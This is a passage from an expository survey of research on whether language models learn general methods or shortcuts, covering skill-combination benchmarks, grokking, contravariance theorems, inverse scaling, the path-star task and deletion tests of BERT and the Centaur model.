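The models that Yu and colleagues tested are long out of date, but Skill-Mix is still used to test small models. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught a 3-billion-parameter model two skills separately by adding a new vocabulary item for each. The model could then combine the skills without being trained on the combination.

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test of larger models. The test has 300 tasks, each with two to ten steps. Each step depends on earlier answers and needs a skill from a different field than the step before. For example, a task might start with a mathematical derivation and then use the result to plan a schedule. For comparison, the models also answered multi-step questions that needed only one skill. The table gives average accuracy in five fields, including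 mathematics, coding and planning.

| Model | One skill (%) | Several skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 15.8 |

The three large models lost about five points each when they had to switch skills, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B lost nearly half its accuracy. So the large models kept most of their competence when skills were combined. This is better evidence than a Skill-Mix score because a program can check the answers to most steps. The large models lost the most on planning, more than 11 points each. The most common failure at later steps was to keep using the previous step's skill and answer format after the task had changed.

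## Theorems that harder tasks leave fewer solutions

A model could memorise a few hundred combinations of skills, but it needs a more compact solution to handle billions. Some researchers see this as an example of a general rule that harder tasks, and larger sets of tasks, have fewer possible solutions, so shortcuts should stop working as tasks become harder or more numerous.

### When a table costs more than an algorithm

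There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and each answer takes about 8 bits to store. Suppose a program that adds any two numbers takes 4,000 bits. A table of answers is then smaller than the program for fewer than 500 sums and larger for more. A third option is a set of narrow rules that takes 2,000 bits and gets 95% of sums right, plus a stored answer for each sum the rules get wrong. The program and rule sizes are invented, but they show how the smallest option can change with the number of sums.

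| Sums to get right | Table (bits) | Narrow rules and exceptions (bits) | Algorithm (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 2,040 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

The table soon becomes far too large, but the narrow rules lose their advantage slowly. If they got 99% of sums right, they would still be smaller than the algorithm at 10,000 sums. The algorithm would become the smaller solution only once the task included larger numbers, which it could add without new rules.

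Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* also uses addition as its example of a general solution replacing a memorised one. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space an addition algorithm would take, but GPT-3's training text contains too many for that, so "the simplest 'arithmetic' model which accurately predicts the data just is arithmetic." This argument leaves out the middle column. Language models appear to use a bag of heuristics for arithmetic, so they may have passed the first crossover without reaching the second.

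Training doesn't involve counting bits, but developers often add a penalty for large internal numbers, called weight decay, that can have a similar effect. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay favours whichever mechanism gives confident answers using the smallest numbers. Each new example increases the size of the numbers needed for memorising, whereas a general method already covers it. Above some critical number of examples, the general method therefore needs smaller numbers than memorising does.

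This would explain a strange pattern in small networks. For *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network on division in arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as hours wrap round at 12. It fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps, but got almost no other problems right for tens of thousands of steps, before reaching at least 99% accuracy on them after about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. According to Varma and colleagues, it happens because the network learns the general method more slowly than it memorises, but the general method is more efficient once learned. They predicted that a grokked network would go back to memorising if they continued to train it on fewer than a critical number of examples, and it did. A network trained on close to that number got only 83% of new problems right.

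Language models have too little memory to store most of their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and reports that they memorise until they reach that capacity and then begin to generalise. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens could store less than a quarter of a bit per token. But this is an average, and memorising a kind of problem that appears only a few times in the training text still takes little capacity, even for a model that has found general methods for common problems.

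### From one hard task to many tasks

Philosopher Rosa Cao and neuroscientist Daniel Yamins published the general idea in 2024 as the *contravariance principle*. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why networks trained on tasks such as recognising objects resemble parts of the brain. They stated the principle informally, without defining difficulty or the number of solutions mathematically.

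*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) applies the principle to many tasks at once. Its *multitask scaling hypothesis* is that fewer internal representations will work for a large set of tasks than for a smaller one. The paper treats next-token prediction as a large set of tasks, since predicting different texts takes different skills.

Harder tasks leave fewer solutions partly as a matter of logic. A system can answer eight yes-or-no questions in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Each question it must get right halves the number of acceptable ways, so three such questions leave 32, and all eight leave one. But repeating an earlier question eliminates nothing. In the same way, more training text eliminates a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the new text. A billion more sentences in which "Paris" goes with "France" would not eliminate the shortcut of predicting "France"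 whenever "Paris" appears.

The logic also limits only the answers, and many mechanisms can give the same answers. To address this, Huh and colleagues add two more hypotheses. The first is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation. The second is that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that this preference is stronger in larger networks.

Huh and colleagues found some evidence of convergence. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike internally. Language models that predicted text better also arranged captions more like the way vision models arranged the matching pictures. The researchers measured this by taking the items closest to a given item in one model and checking what share of them were also closest to it in the other. The share rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They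 leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also accept that shortcuts may be more efficient for systems built for a single purpose.

### What the 2026 theorems prove

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized the contravariance principle for networks built from layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear step, such as replacing negative totals with zero. A unit is *used* if this nonlinear step affects the next layer on the task's inputs.

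They define a task's difficulty for a particular layer as the smallest number of units that a network of the given design must use in that layer to bring its loss below a chosen level. A layer is *minimal* if none of its units is redundant, so each unit's function can be told apart from the others'.

Two networks agree *weakly* at a layer if a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's. They agree *strongly* if their individual units match one to one, apart from scale.

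The first theorem applies to two networks that agree weakly at two adjacent layers. If the earlier layer has *d* units and the task requires using at least *m* of them, then at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units must match one to one. For example, if the task requires 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 80% must match. The proof relies on the bend that each unit's nonlinear step puts in its output. A linear formula cannot remove or create a bend, so the bends in the two networks must line up.

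The second theorem applies to networks whose layers are minimal. If two such networks agree weakly at the last layer compared, they agree strongly at every earlier one. There are exceptions, but a network with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being one. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions for networks that agree only approximately.

Both theorems assume some agreement between two networks and derive further agreement from it. Neither counts the solutions to a task. Two models that predicted text perfectly would give the same output probabilities. Real models make different mistakes, and the guaranteed agreement in earlier layers weakens as those differences grow.

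Large language models also may not be minimal. Training could leave several copies of a mechanism in the same layer, and it could favour the exceptional parameter settings, since it doesn't choose parameters at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect training to favour those settings, but they call testing both assumptions a key task for future work. They suspect that language models use many of their units, because making models larger still lowers the loss. Researchers could test this by removing units and measuring how much the loss rises.

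Even if two networks matched unit for unit, that would not show that either understood anything, because both could be using the same collection of heuristics. The definition of minimality rules out redundant units but does not require a general method.

### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, addresses more directly what a system knows. Its main theorem concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *world model* is an estimate of these probabilities.

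Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. In one example, a robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. It does best by choosing whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice is evidence about the odds. A bookmaker could similarly learn what a gambler believes about a biased coin by offering bets on different numbers of heads and noting where the gambler switches sides. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that recovers the probabilities of the agent's world from such choices.

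Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to *n* subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of some change is *P*, the procedure's estimate of it is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table shows this limit for a change with probability 1/2 and an agent at least 90% as successful as the best possible one.

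| Number of subgoals | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 |

With two subgoals, the limit on the error is useless, because an estimate of a probability of 1/2 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. With 1,001 subgoals, the agent's choices must contain quite accurate information about its world. This is true even of an agent only 10% as successful as the best possible agent on goals of that length, for which the limit would be 0.07.

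Rare events are an exception. If a change has a probability of 0.001, the limit for the better agent with 101 subgoals is 0.0047, almost five times that probability, so the agent could treat the change as impossible. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing about the probabilities from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind.

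They also tested their procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to a text predictor, which chooses no actions and pursues no goals during pretraining. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks is a closer match, although its environment isn't finite and the model observes only part of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

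The theorem also holds regardless of how the agent works internally. An enormous lookup table with a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy it, because anyone could recover the probabilities from the table's entries. Richens and colleagues note that they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. So the theorem alone doesn't establish that an internal model produces the agent's outputs.

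### The price of exceptions

Dittrich and Kinne (2025) explain in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* why a varied world might make shortcuts less efficient. In their simplest example, a system predicts a yes-or-no answer from two clues. One clue always matches the answer, while the other matches it in one context and is always wrong in another. The system isn't told which context it is in.

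A system that relies on the unreliable clue makes errors whenever the context changes, so its total extra loss grows in proportion to the number of predictions. The total grows much more slowly for a system that uses the reliable clue, because it has extra loss only while it is learning. The first system could instead learn an exception for each context, but storing the exceptions takes extra bits, which Dittrich and Kinne call an "exception tax". Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits plus 30 for each new context, and a stable rule takes 1,000 bits. The shortcut takes fewer bits than the rule only when there are fewer than 30 new contexts.

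Their sketch of the crossover isn't based on measurements, but they propose a way to test it. Experimenters would train systems in a growing number of contexts, with a shortcut that changes from one context to the next and a rule that stays the same. As the number of contexts grows, the extra loss should rise linearly for systems that use the shortcut and level off for systems able to learn the stable rule. If the two losses don't separate, the theory is wrong or incomplete.

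Even if the theory holds up when tested, it won't apply to every shortcut. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that a misleading clue can remain reliable in every context a system encounters, for instance because the same flaw affects all the data. The system then has no exceptions to store. The theory also assumes a limited budget, and a larger model can store more exceptions.

### When larger models did worse

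Greater scale can even strengthen a shortcut. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest they ran to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, though no entry met the standard for the top two prize levels.

In one winning task, the prompt asked for a quote that ended in the word "heavy" and began "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to prefer "fonder". Another prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, and larger models were more likely to answer 3. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the larger models relied more on memorised text and less on the prompt. Training had encouraged this, since "fonder" is almost always the right prediction after those words, and so had narrowed the range of solutions towards ones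 that failed on prompts like these.

In a third task, models had to choose whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon. Small models scored at about chance. Larger ones could handle the format but answered as if the "not" were absent, so they did worse than chance.

This explanation suggests that even larger models should recover once they can handle the "not". *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested Google's PaLM, with up to 540 billion parameters, on all 11 tasks. Performance still declined steadily with size on only four. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved with size. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on those four tasks that had declined steadily.

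GPT-4 was almost perfect at a logic task that most earlier large models had failed, but the right answer to every question in that task was "Yes", so a bias toward one answer could produce a very high or very low score. On the task with the altered quotes, GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

Inverse scaling now occurs in only a minority of cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found inverse scaling on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied 375 cases in which a larger open-weight model did worse than a smaller one on questions about images. When both models reasoned step by step, the smaller one still did clearly better in 96 cases, and the larger one did better in 101.

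### One picture from two networks

A system that gets everything right may still be disorderly inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by comparing two small networks whose pictures of a skull look identical. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder produced the first network by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked and breeding variations of them. The researchers trained the second to copy the first one's output.

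The networks are very different inside. The first represents the skull's symmetry in its early layers and reuses it for both sides of the face. The second builds the two sides separately from disjointed pieces, which become symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single parameter in the first network can alter the width of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the second it produces meaningless distortions.

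Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation *fractured*, because it splits one idea into several unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because things that should be independent interfere with each other. They suspect that language models have the same problem, partly because training exposes them to arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model might then develop makeshift arithmetic just for calculus before it learns a general method.

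As evidence, they report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but with three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but it could have learned either a single way of counting or only more separate ones, since both would give the right answers.

Yamins and Nayebi's theorems cover only networks that meet certain conditions, so the two skulls don't contradict them. The skulls show why those conditions matter, because two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently. Producing a single picture is also an easy task compared with predicting language. Kumar and colleagues say that training on trillions of skulls could force a network to discover symmetry, or might only produce a more accurate patchwork.

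Ordinary training can at least be steered away from such patchworks. Sheppard and colleagues added a second network that learned to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular and symmetrical internals. In the division task, the best version of this training reduced the typical number of steps before grokking by a factor of about 12. The original network could also learn a general way to divide, but it spent most of its training answering the training examples perfectly before it did.

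## The path-star task: when next-token training itself teaches a shortcut

Sheppard and colleagues' network learned to divide only after a long delay. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan describe a task that several networks never learned, although its general solution is simple. They argue that next-token training caused the failure by revealing most of each answer to the networks.

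### One choice among five

A *path-star graph* consists of numbered points joined by arrows. Several arms of equal length lead out from one start point, and none of them branches. Here is one with five arms:

- 40 → 17 → 83 → 5 → 62
- 40 → 71 → 9 → 34 → 28
- 40 → 3 → 56 → 90 → 11
- 40 → 66 → 22 → 47 → 75
- 40 → 14 → 38 → 51 → 8

The prompt lists the 20 arrows in random order, followed by the start point and the end of one arm. If the prompt ends with 40 and 28, the model should write "40, 71, 9, 34, 28".

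The easy way to solve this is to work backwards. Only one arrow leads to 28, and it comes from 34. The arrow to 34 comes from 9, and the arrow to 9 comes from 71. But the model has to write 71 before it writes 9 or 34, so it must take all three backward steps internally before it makes its first choice.

### How the training fails

During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even when it would have written different ones. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. It leads to failure on the path-star task as follows.

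1. To predict 9, the model receives the prompt and "40, 71". It only has to find the arrow that starts at 71. The same rule gives 34 and then 28, and it never uses the target.
2. The model learns this rule quickly, and its surprise at these three tokens falls to almost nothing. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.
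3. The rule can't predict 71, because five arrows start at 40. A model that knows only the rule gives each of the five points a probability of 1/5, so its surprise is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.
4. Those 2.3 bits are now the only signal that could teach the model to work backwards. But a model that has learned one or two of the backward steps still predicts 71 no better than chance, so training has no partial success to build on.
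5. The model eventually reduces its training loss by memorising the first choice for each training graph, which doesn't help with new graphs.

The fourth step matters more as the arms get longer. If the model had to pick the right operation from ten candidates at each step, three steps would have 1,000 possible combinations and ten steps would have 10 billion. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, this growth makes learning from the first choice alone take exponentially long.

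The hard token here is common, unlike the culprit's name in a detective novel. It is one in every five tokens and adds 2.3 bits to the loss in every example, yet the model still doesn't learn to predict it. This failure is a counterexample to the first premise of Sutskever's argument, that next-token training keeps making a model better at predicting text.

### What the networks learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three networks, training each on 200,000 graphs. GPT-Mini was a 12-layer transformer, the usual design for language models, trained from scratch. GPT-2 Large had 36 layers and had already been pretrained on web text. Mamba, also trained from scratch, had 12 layers and a different design, which processes text recurrently. The table gives the percentage of new five-arm graphs that each network solved, where guessing would solve 20%.

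| Training method | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Predicting only the first choice | – | 18.9 | – |
| Dummy tokens instead of the correct earlier ones | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Writing the arm backwards | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |

With ordinary training, all three networks fitted their training graphs but scored at about chance on new ones, including graphs with two arms and graphs with ten. To rule out grokking, the researchers kept training the networks that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data.

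When the researchers supplied a random first choice of arm on five-arm graphs, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the target. This confirmed that the networks had learned the cheat.

The other training methods help locate the problem. When a network writes the arm backwards, each point follows from a single arrow, and all three networks learned to do this. With dummy tokens, a network can't use the cheat and has to work out the whole arm from the prompt. The two smaller networks failed to learn this, but GPT-2 Large succeeded, starting with the points nearest the target. Predicting only the first choice was as hard as the full task, so the cheat interferes with learning that choice only by removing the help that the later points could have given.

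Later researchers found other methods that work. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several upcoming tokens at once. With ordinary training, accuracy on two-arm graphs stayed at 50% however much data they used. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100%. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports nearly perfect accuracy on five-arm graphs for models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, although some training runs failed.

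The shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues described still work on new examples of the same kind. The Clever Hans cheat fails even on those, because it relies on correct earlier tokens, which the model doesn't have when it writes its own answer. Training on more graphs wouldn't make the model less likely to learn the cheat, since it works on all of them.

### A 33-bit answer with one hard choice

The path-star task shows that an answer can be specific to its prompt even when little of the answer depends on the prompt's hard part. Bachmann and Nagarajan chose the points' numbers from 100 possibilities, so any particular sequence of five different numbers is the right answer to about one prompt in 9 billion, a specificity of 33 bits.

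A model that ignores the target and copies out a random arm still produces a reply with most of the bits in the right answer. A particular sequence is one of the five arms in about one prompt in 1.8 billion, so a reply that matches any arm has 30.7 bits, and choosing the right arm adds only 2.3. With two arms of 20 points each, the right answer has about 130 bits, only one of which depends on the target. The networks wrote out these arms fluently but chose the wrong one half the time.

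A tester has to measure a reply's length, its specificity and its accuracy on the deciding token separately. In this task, the tester could keep the same graph and ask for the path to each of the five ends in turn. A model that ignores the target would have at most a (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125, chance of getting all five right, however long the arms were.

A detective novel can have the same structure if the detective names the culprit first and explains afterwards. During training, the model receives the culprit's correct name before it predicts the explanation. It can then work out much of the explanation from the name, so predicting the explanation may teach it little about how to find the culprit.

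Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate about a similar problem with plot twists. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex and later reveals that he was a double agent who lost their fight on purpose. A model can predict this explanation from the earlier text without learning that the story's writer must have planned the explanation from the start. They expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then improvise explanations, but they haven't tested this.

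### Compounding errors are a different problem

A better-known criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, its chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and others have made this argument.

The compounding-error argument assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor that makes occasional mistakes. In the path-star task, training fails to produce one, and the error comes at the first choice. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave GPT-Mini the correct first choice, it completed the arm almost perfectly, even on arms of 40 points, so compounding errors did not cause its failure.

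The two problems also need different remedies. A program that checks each step and backtracks can correct occasional slips. It could also solve a five-arm graph by rejecting arms that end at the wrong point, which would take about five attempts on average. But if a task required ten such choices and the program could check only the final result, it would need nearly 10 million attempts, so the model would have to learn to choose well.

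Neither problem shows that a next-token predictor can't plan. Any probability distribution over texts can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token predictor would solve every path-star graph. The experiments cast doubt on whether training will produce one.

### Easier examples make the task learnable

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that the failure comes from a peculiarity of the task. Small transformers trained in the ordinary way failed even on graphs with nine points. But several minor changes made small graphs learnable, and most of them kept next-token training.

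One change hid or replaced some of the correct earlier tokens, so the model couldn't always rely on the cheat. Another let the target be any point on an arm, not only its end. In the example above, a prompt might ask for the arm containing 9. The model then needs only one backward step to find 71, and it can build up from there to prompts that need two or three steps. Training on arms of different lengths helped in the same way.

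Changing the target or the length leaves the cheat available, so preventing it isn't essential. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs examples that break the task into easier parts. The original task gives the model too much information about the later points and no easy version of the first choice. Frydenlund also found that models often couldn't match the first point of an arm to its end, even when they already had one of the two. This suggests that the difficulty is following several arrows internally rather than choosing between arms.

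This is a strong reason not to treat the path-star task as proof that next-token training can't teach planning. But all of Frydenlund's methods failed as the graphs grew, and it is still unknown why the model needs easier examples.

Larger models have a similar limit. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models only for the first choice and trained each one on arms of a single length. A small transformer did better than chance when the arms had three points after the start, but not four, the shortest length in the original experiments. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, managed seven with a few examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off.

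Some models that had learned to solve arms of five points also did better than chance on arms of up to eight, although training directly on six, seven or eight points had failed. They could carry out the longer search but couldn't learn it from the final answer alone. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward steps, the models learned to solve arms of 20 points in 20 training updates.

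### Does ordinary text have this structure?

In an FAQ about the paper, Nagarajan agrees that the complete failure requires arms that don't branch, whereas natural-language text can usually continue in several ways. He also expects models to solve the task if they train on arms of different lengths. He writes that current chatbots' ability to solve it is no objection, because the experiment is about whether next-token training would teach a model a skill it doesn't yet have.

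Huang and colleagues tested the effect of branching by replacing the arms with trees in which every point on the way to the target led to two others, so the previous point no longer determined the next. Ordinary training then began to work, and it improved with more data and larger networks. Predicting several tokens at once still did better in most settings, especially when data was scarce. This fits Nagarajan's weaker claim that next-token training can waste information even when it doesn't fail completely.

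It also matters whether the graph is in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one huge path-star graph for all the examples and had networks memorise its arrows during training. The networks then found correct paths along arms they had never seen in full. Points near each other in the graph had similar internal representations, so a search of many steps became roughly a matter of moving towards the target. A model may therefore reason well about facts it learned in training and still fail when a prompt presents new facts with the same structure.

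### How a model learns things it will need later

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how models trained to predict only the next token can still prepare for later ones. When a transformer predicts a token, it can use its internal results from earlier positions. During training, an error at one token can therefore change what the network computes many tokens earlier, which they call *pre-caching*. The network also uses the same parameters at every position, so if a calculation helps at one position, the network may carry it out at others too.

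Pre-caching can teach a model to look ahead only if later predictions benefit from earlier work. In the path-star task they don't, because the previous point and one arrow are enough to predict the next point. Earlier work does help with stories. When Rofin and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories but stopped errors at later tokens from affecting earlier calculations, the loss rose by about 30%, although the models still learned grammatical features about as well.

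But features that a model computes for later use aren't necessarily plans. In Google's Gemma 2, features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less to forecasts of upcoming words than features the model used immediately. Rofin and colleagues take this as evidence that such forecasts work mostly because nearby words depend on similar information. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, does appear to plan its rhymes.

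### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can build on a method that a model learned from next-token training but rarely uses in its answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 50 binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The answer is hard to learn in one step, like the first choice in the path-star task.

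In the training data, a fraction *p* of the examples contain worked solutions, which give the parity of the first digit, then of the first two, and so on up to all 50. The rest give only the final answer. Next-token training teaches the model to write worked solutions correctly and to produce them with probability *p*. Otherwise, it answers in one token and is right half the time.

Suppose the model always writes its most probable next token.

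1. A worked solution starts by repeating the first digit. A short answer matches that digit half the time by chance. The first digit therefore begins the answer with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2.
2. After that digit, the answer continues with probability 2*p*/(1 + *p*) and ends with probability (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).
3. Continuing is more likely only if *p* is greater than 1/3.

If *p* is 1/4, the model stops after one token because stopping has a probability of 60%. Its answers are no better than guesses, even though it has learned how to solve the problem. In the experiment, a small transformer still did no better than chance after more than 10 million examples.

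Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and nearly all the worked solutions are correct, compared with only half the short ones. In the simplest version, each round raises the share of worked solutions from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). One round takes it from 25% to 40%, past the threshold. Starting from 5%, reaching the threshold takes four rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified model. Their transformers also went from chance to 100% accuracy after very little reinforcement learning, as long as it didn't start too early.

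In this case, reinforcement learning made the model use a method it had already learned from prediction. A model may therefore have learned more from text than its most probable answer shows. But this mechanism requires worked solutions in the training data. Nagarajan's *FAQ* asks whether reinforcement learning could also teach skills the model lacks entirely.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it level with a model that had received worked solutions for every problem. In some runs it then did better than that model and produced solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect it was drawing on its original pretraining.

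## Deleting or altering the question: Centaur, the Alice problem and the car wash

In the path-star task, researchers could tell that the networks ignored the target because they had designed every graph. It is much harder to tell which parts of an ordinary prompt a model has used, and experimenters have two main ways to find out. A *deletion test* removes information that the right answer depends on. If the model does just as well without that information, its original score was no evidence that it used it. An *alteration test* keeps the prompt complete but changes it so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A model that relies on a cue the change left in place will still give the familiar answer.

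Both tests can give misleading results. A model can pass a deletion test by inferring the missing text, as some models did when Balepur and colleagues hid the questions in a multiple-choice exam. It can also fail an alteration test because the new wording is confusing, so experimenters need control questions of similar difficulty.

### An argument test and the word "not"

In a well-known 2019 study, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao used both methods to test how BERT, a Google language model that had learned by filling in missing words, reasoned about arguments. Each question gave a claim, a reason for it and two assumptions, and the model had to pick the assumption that made the reason support the claim. One claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. This follows if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do. BERT scored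 almost as well as untrained people.

Niven and Kao noticed that words such as "not" appeared more often in the right assumption than in the wrong one. When they deleted the claim and the reason, BERT still did much better than chance, although nobody could work out the answer from what remained. They then wrote a second version of each question with the claim reversed. When the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the right one. Every cue word now appeared equally often in right and wrong assumptions, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

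### Centaur without its instructions

A similar dispute began in 2025 over Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), researchers transcribed 160 experiments into text, covering about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. Each transcript contained the instructions, everything the participant saw and every choice they made. The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, counting the loss only on the tokens that recorded them.

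They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, then on experiments unlike those in training. The table gives Centaur's average loss in bits per choice, next to the losses of Llama without fine-tuning and of models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
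| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gambling task with three options, a number absent from training | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 2.38 | 2.77 | – |

A loss of 0.63 bits means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made. The specialised models gave it about 57%.

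In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) of Zhejiang University asked whether Centaur did this by understanding the tasks. They picked the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best. In one, participants see trees that vary in leafiness and branchiness, and learn which kinds grow well in each of two gardens by pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding changed the transcripts in three ways.

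- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of what each participant saw, chose and won.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" at every choice, whatever else the text said.

When the instructions were deleted or replaced, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. But every change made its predictions significantly worse. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur is sensitive to context but doesn't truly understand instructions, and that it relies on statistical cues such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) had also traced much of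 Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the critique a little differently, saying that the new instruction was "Please choose option A" and that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers. But Liu and Ding measured the probability Centaur gave to the choices people had made, correct or not. Under the false instruction, the transcript shows a participant who often pressed keys other than J. The best prediction, even for a psychologist who understood every word, is that this participant will keep ignoring the instruction.

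Deleting the instructions is also a weak test here, because a reader could work out the task from the remaining record, which mentions trees, gardens, the points each choice earned and the points the other choice would have earned. Centaur's success with the bare choices is better evidence of a shortcut, because those choices contain nothing about trees.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, deleted information in smaller steps and from many more experiments. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 experiments. For each deletion, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over chance survived:

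retention = (chance loss − loss after deletion) / (chance loss − loss with the full prompt).

For a choice between two keys, the chance loss is 1 bit. If a model's loss rises from 0.6 bits with the full prompt to 1.05 bits after a deletion, its retention is (1 − 1.05) / (1 − 0.6), or about −0.12. A negative value means the model would have done better by giving both keys equal probability.

| What the prompt contained | Average retention |
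|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" for what participants saw and won | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

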